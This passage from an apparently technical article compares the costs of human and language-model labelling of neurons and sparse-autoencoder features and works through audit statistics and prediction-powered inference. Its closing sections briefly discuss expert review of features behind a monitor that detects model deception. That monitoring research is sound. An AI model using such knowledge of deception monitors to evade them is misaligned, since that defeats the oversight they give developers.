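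A program that runs its own experiments, such as MAIA, costs far more. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), the earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues paid $65 to describe 100 neurons in one network with MAIA and $116 to describe 100 in another. These totals include second attempts on about 10 and 20 neurons, respectively, for which the first run produced no description.

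| Task | Date | Cost per item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker describes an image unit in one sentence | 2022 | $0.08 | MILANNOTATIONS |
| Crowd worker judges whether one image contains a concept | 2025 | $0.004 | Oikarinen and colleagues |
| Crowd workers check one description with 540 such judgements | 2026 | $2.16 | *Beyond Top Activations* |
| Expert describes a text neuron's highest or lowest values | 2024 | 3.6 minutes | Choi and colleagues |
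| Language models write and rank descriptions for both | 2024 | $0.046 | Choi and colleagues |
| Language model describes a sparse autoencoder feature once | July 2024 | $0.00016 to $0.0034 | EleutherAI |
| Language model checks a description on five texts | July 2024 | $0.00013 to $0.0025 | EleutherAI |
| MAIA runs experiments on an image neuron and describes it | 2025 | $0.65 to $1.16 | Oikarinen and colleagues |

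Most of these prices are not directly comparable. For example, a sentence about 15 pictures cost $0.08, and a description of a feature in a language model cost $0.00016. The first price is 500 times the second, but that ratio is little help in estimating what either worker would charge for the other's task.

Choi and colleagues provide the closest comparison, because the expert and the machine described the same neurons from the same examples. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, 3.6 minutes of the expert's time cost $3.60. The machine price covers two descriptions per neuron, so each description costs $0.023, about 1/150 of the expert's price. The machine price excludes the researchers' time and the computation needed to find the top examples.

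The machine prices are more than two years old, but the token counts make them easy to update. If a model charges *a* dollars per million input tokens and *b* dollars per million output tokens, a million explanations cost about

963*a* + 30*b*

dollars. At $1 and $5, that is about $1,100. If the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the cost rises to about $3,600.

Checking descriptions used to cost much more than writing them. In Bills and colleagues' method, a language model predicts the activation at every token, which takes about 24,000 input tokens for five texts. In EleutherAI's detection method, the model instead predicts which whole texts activate the feature, which takes fewer than 800. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this lowers the cost per million features from $96,000 to $2,540. Cheaper checks let researchers discard poor descriptions without a person reading them,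 although they still rely on a language model to identify the poor ones.

### A million labels or an audit of 400

Suppose a project needs labels for a million items. Three crowd descriptions for each item, at $0.08 apiece, would cost

1,000,000 × 3 × $0.08 = $240,000

Alternatively, a language model could label everything, and people could check a random sample of 400 labels. At the same price per item, the check costs 400 × 3 × $0.08 = $96. If 360 of the 400 labels are right, the estimated accuracy is 90%, with a standard error of

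√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, or about 3 points. The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so 400 labels give the same precision for ten million items as for one million.

Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random fraction of machine explanations, such as 5%. For estimating overall accuracy, a fixed number works better than a percentage. In a dataset of 1,000 labels, 5% is 50 labels, and the margin of error at 90% accuracy is about 8 points. In a dataset of a million, 5% is 50,000 labels, and the margin is 0.3 points, which is more precise than almost anyone needs. A large sample does help cover different kinds of features and levels of difficulty, which is another of their aims. Estimating accuracy separately for 20 kinds of features, each with a margin of about 3 points at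 90% accuracy, would take 400 labels per kind, or 8,000 in total, and cost $1,920.

### Why real audits cost more

The $96 price is right only if checking a label costs no more than writing a short sentence about 15 pictures. A proper check also needs inputs outside the top-activating examples. 400 checks would cost $864 at the $2.16 per description in *Beyond Top Activations*. An expert who spent 3.6 minutes on each label would need 24 hours for all 400. Instructions, test questions and discussion of disputed cases would add to both the cost and the time.

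Auditors also make mistakes. If they give the wrong verdict on 13% of labels, a dataset with 90% accuracy will appear to have an accuracy of

0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.13 = 0.796

because they reject many correct labels and accept a few wrong ones. Researchers who know the error rate can correct for it:

(0.796 − 0.13) / (1 − 2 × 0.13) = 0.9

The correction also magnifies the random error, so the margin grows from 3 points to more than 5. Bringing it back to 3 would take about 1,300 labels instead of 400. The researchers would also need items with known answers to measure the auditors' error rate.

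A well-written label can mislead auditors as well. Barez and colleagues warn that people may trust automated explanations too much because they appear rigorous and comprehensive. Auditors could write their own description before seeing the machine's, but this takes longer than approving or rejecting one. Barez and colleagues also recommend not telling reviewers which explanations an automatic check has flagged, since reviewers would then know where to expect errors.

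### Errors that an audit misses

A random audit can miss some errors because they are rare. If 1,000 of a million features matter for safety, a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, an estimated accuracy of 90% would not measure how accurate the labels of those features are. The audit also does not identify the roughly 100,000 wrong labels in the full set.

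Auditors miss other errors because they make the same ones as the machine. If both see only the top-activating examples, the auditor may approve a label that is too narrow, and auditing a larger sample would produce more such approvals. Showing auditors a wider range of inputs would help more than hiring more auditors.

Barez and colleagues point out that one model can repeat the same mistake across every feature it explains, while human investigators are somewhat independent of each other. They suggest generating explanations several times, with different models or settings, and sending inconsistent ones for review. This catches errors that vary between runs. But if two models learned the same misconception from similar training text, their explanations will agree and won't be sent for review.

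### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

A small human sample can improve an estimate as well as check it. Suppose researchers want to know what share of a million features respond to grammar rather than subject matter. A language model classifies all of them and puts the share at 30%. People classify a random 400, with these results:

| | Person: grammar | Person: subject matter |
|---|---|---|
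| Model: grammar | 96 | 24 |
| Model: subject matter | 8 | 272 |

In this sample, the model's share is 30% (120/400) and the human annotators' share is 26% (104/400). If the human labels are right, the machine estimate is about 4 points too high, and classifying another million features with the same model would not reduce this error. The standard error of an estimate from n human labels alone is √(0.26 × 0.74 / n), which falls to 4 points at n = 120. Therefore, 120 careful human labels are about as informative for this question as a million machine labels.

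Prediction-powered inference combines the two. It takes the average of all the machine labels and adds the average human correction from the small sample:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f_i + (1/n) Σ (y_j − f_j)

The first sum runs over all N machine labels f_i, which are 1 for grammar and 0 otherwise. The second sum runs over the n items that also have a human label y_j. In the example, the average correction is (8 − 24)/400 = −0.04, so the estimate is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26. If the sample is random, the correction removes the machine's bias on average, even when its cause is unknown.

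When N is much larger than n, the variance is approximately

Var(θ̂) ≈ Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

The first term is negligible because N is a million. For the second, the difference y − f is −1 for 24 items, 1 for 8 items and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 32/400 − 0.04² = 0.0784, which gives a standard error of √(0.0784/400) = 0.014 and a margin of 2.7 points. The human labels alone would have a variance of 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924 and a margin of 4.3 points. Matching the combined estimate with human labels alone would take about 980 items.

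The machine labels therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by about 580. At $0.08 per label, this saves $46, which would barely pay for the time needed to set up the calculation. At the assumed expert price of $3.60 per label, it saves about $2,100.

Poor machine labels can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. In this example, that would happen if the model erred on more than about 19% of items, equally often in both directions. Researchers can guard against this by multiplying the machine labels by a factor λ in both sums. The best λ is approximately the covariance of y and f divided by the variance of f. If the machine labels are unrelated to the truth, this λ is close to zero, and the estimate is close to the average of the human labels.

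The correction depends on accurate human labels. If people and the model misclassify a feature in the same way, y − f is zero for that feature and the error remains. The method also assumes that people label a random sample of features. If they label only the ones that look interesting, the average correction may not apply to the rest.

### When to pay for people

An audit is the clearest case for paying human annotators, because a few hundred labels can show whether a million others are good enough to use. The results should be able to change the team's decision, so a team that would publish its catalogue at 70% accuracy as readily as at 95% does not need an audit.

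Human labels are also useful for a held-out evaluation set. If one language model writes both the training and the test answers for a verbalizer, the verbalizer can score well by learning that model's habits. Human answers avoid this if the annotators don't start from machine drafts. The set can be fairly small. A study needs about 900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a verbalizer that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 85% of the time, though fewer may be enough if both answer the same questions. Labeling 900 questions costs $216 with three $0.08 labels per question, or $3,240 with one $3.60 expert label per question.

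In specialist subjects, the right comparison may be between an expert and a crowd worker, because cheap human labels can be worse than machine ones. Oikarinen and colleagues note that judging descriptions in these subjects may require expert raters. A crowd worker might label a feature "chemical names" when a chemist would notice that it responds only to solvents. Before hiring chemists to label a whole catalogue, a team could have one chemist and the language model label the same 50 features. If the chemist's labels predict activity on new texts no better than the model's, the extra cost is hard to justify.

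Human labels are worth the most for the few units that a safety claim depends on. Barez and colleagues recommend labeling many features automatically, then having human investigators examine those with safety-relevant descriptions. Suppose a developer claims that a monitor can detect deception from the activations of 20 features. At $60 an hour, having an expert spend three hours on each feature would cost $3,600 in total. In three hours, the expert could read examples from the feature's whole activation range, write similar texts that should leave it inactive, and examine what happens when researchers turn it up or down.

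The weak point of this division of work is the machine's first selection. If 1,000 features matter for safety and the machine labels identify 800 of them, experts never see the other 200. Checking 400 random features from the remainder would have an 8% chance of finding any of them. Selecting features by how active they are on texts that contain the behaviour would avoid relying on the labels.

### When more human labels add nothing

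More human labels do not help when the activation lacks the information, as in the example of the two closed bridges. Researchers need to take the activation from a later token or ask a different question instead.

Human labels also add nothing when the data already include the answer, such as the next words of a web page or a secret word that researchers trained into a model.

For clear topics in short texts, an extra human tagger may add little once a language model agrees closely with careful people. More labels may also add little to an audit that already answers its question. Going from 400 labels to 1,600 halves the margin of error from 3 points to 1.5, which matters only if a decision depends on the difference. With enough labels, the sampling error becomes smaller than the uncertainty about the auditors' own error rate, and the money is better spent on clearer instructions or more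 careful auditors.

More annotators also can't establish whether a model uses a feature. Ten people may agree that the feature's top examples concern deception, but only an intervention can show whether the feature contributes to deceptive answers.
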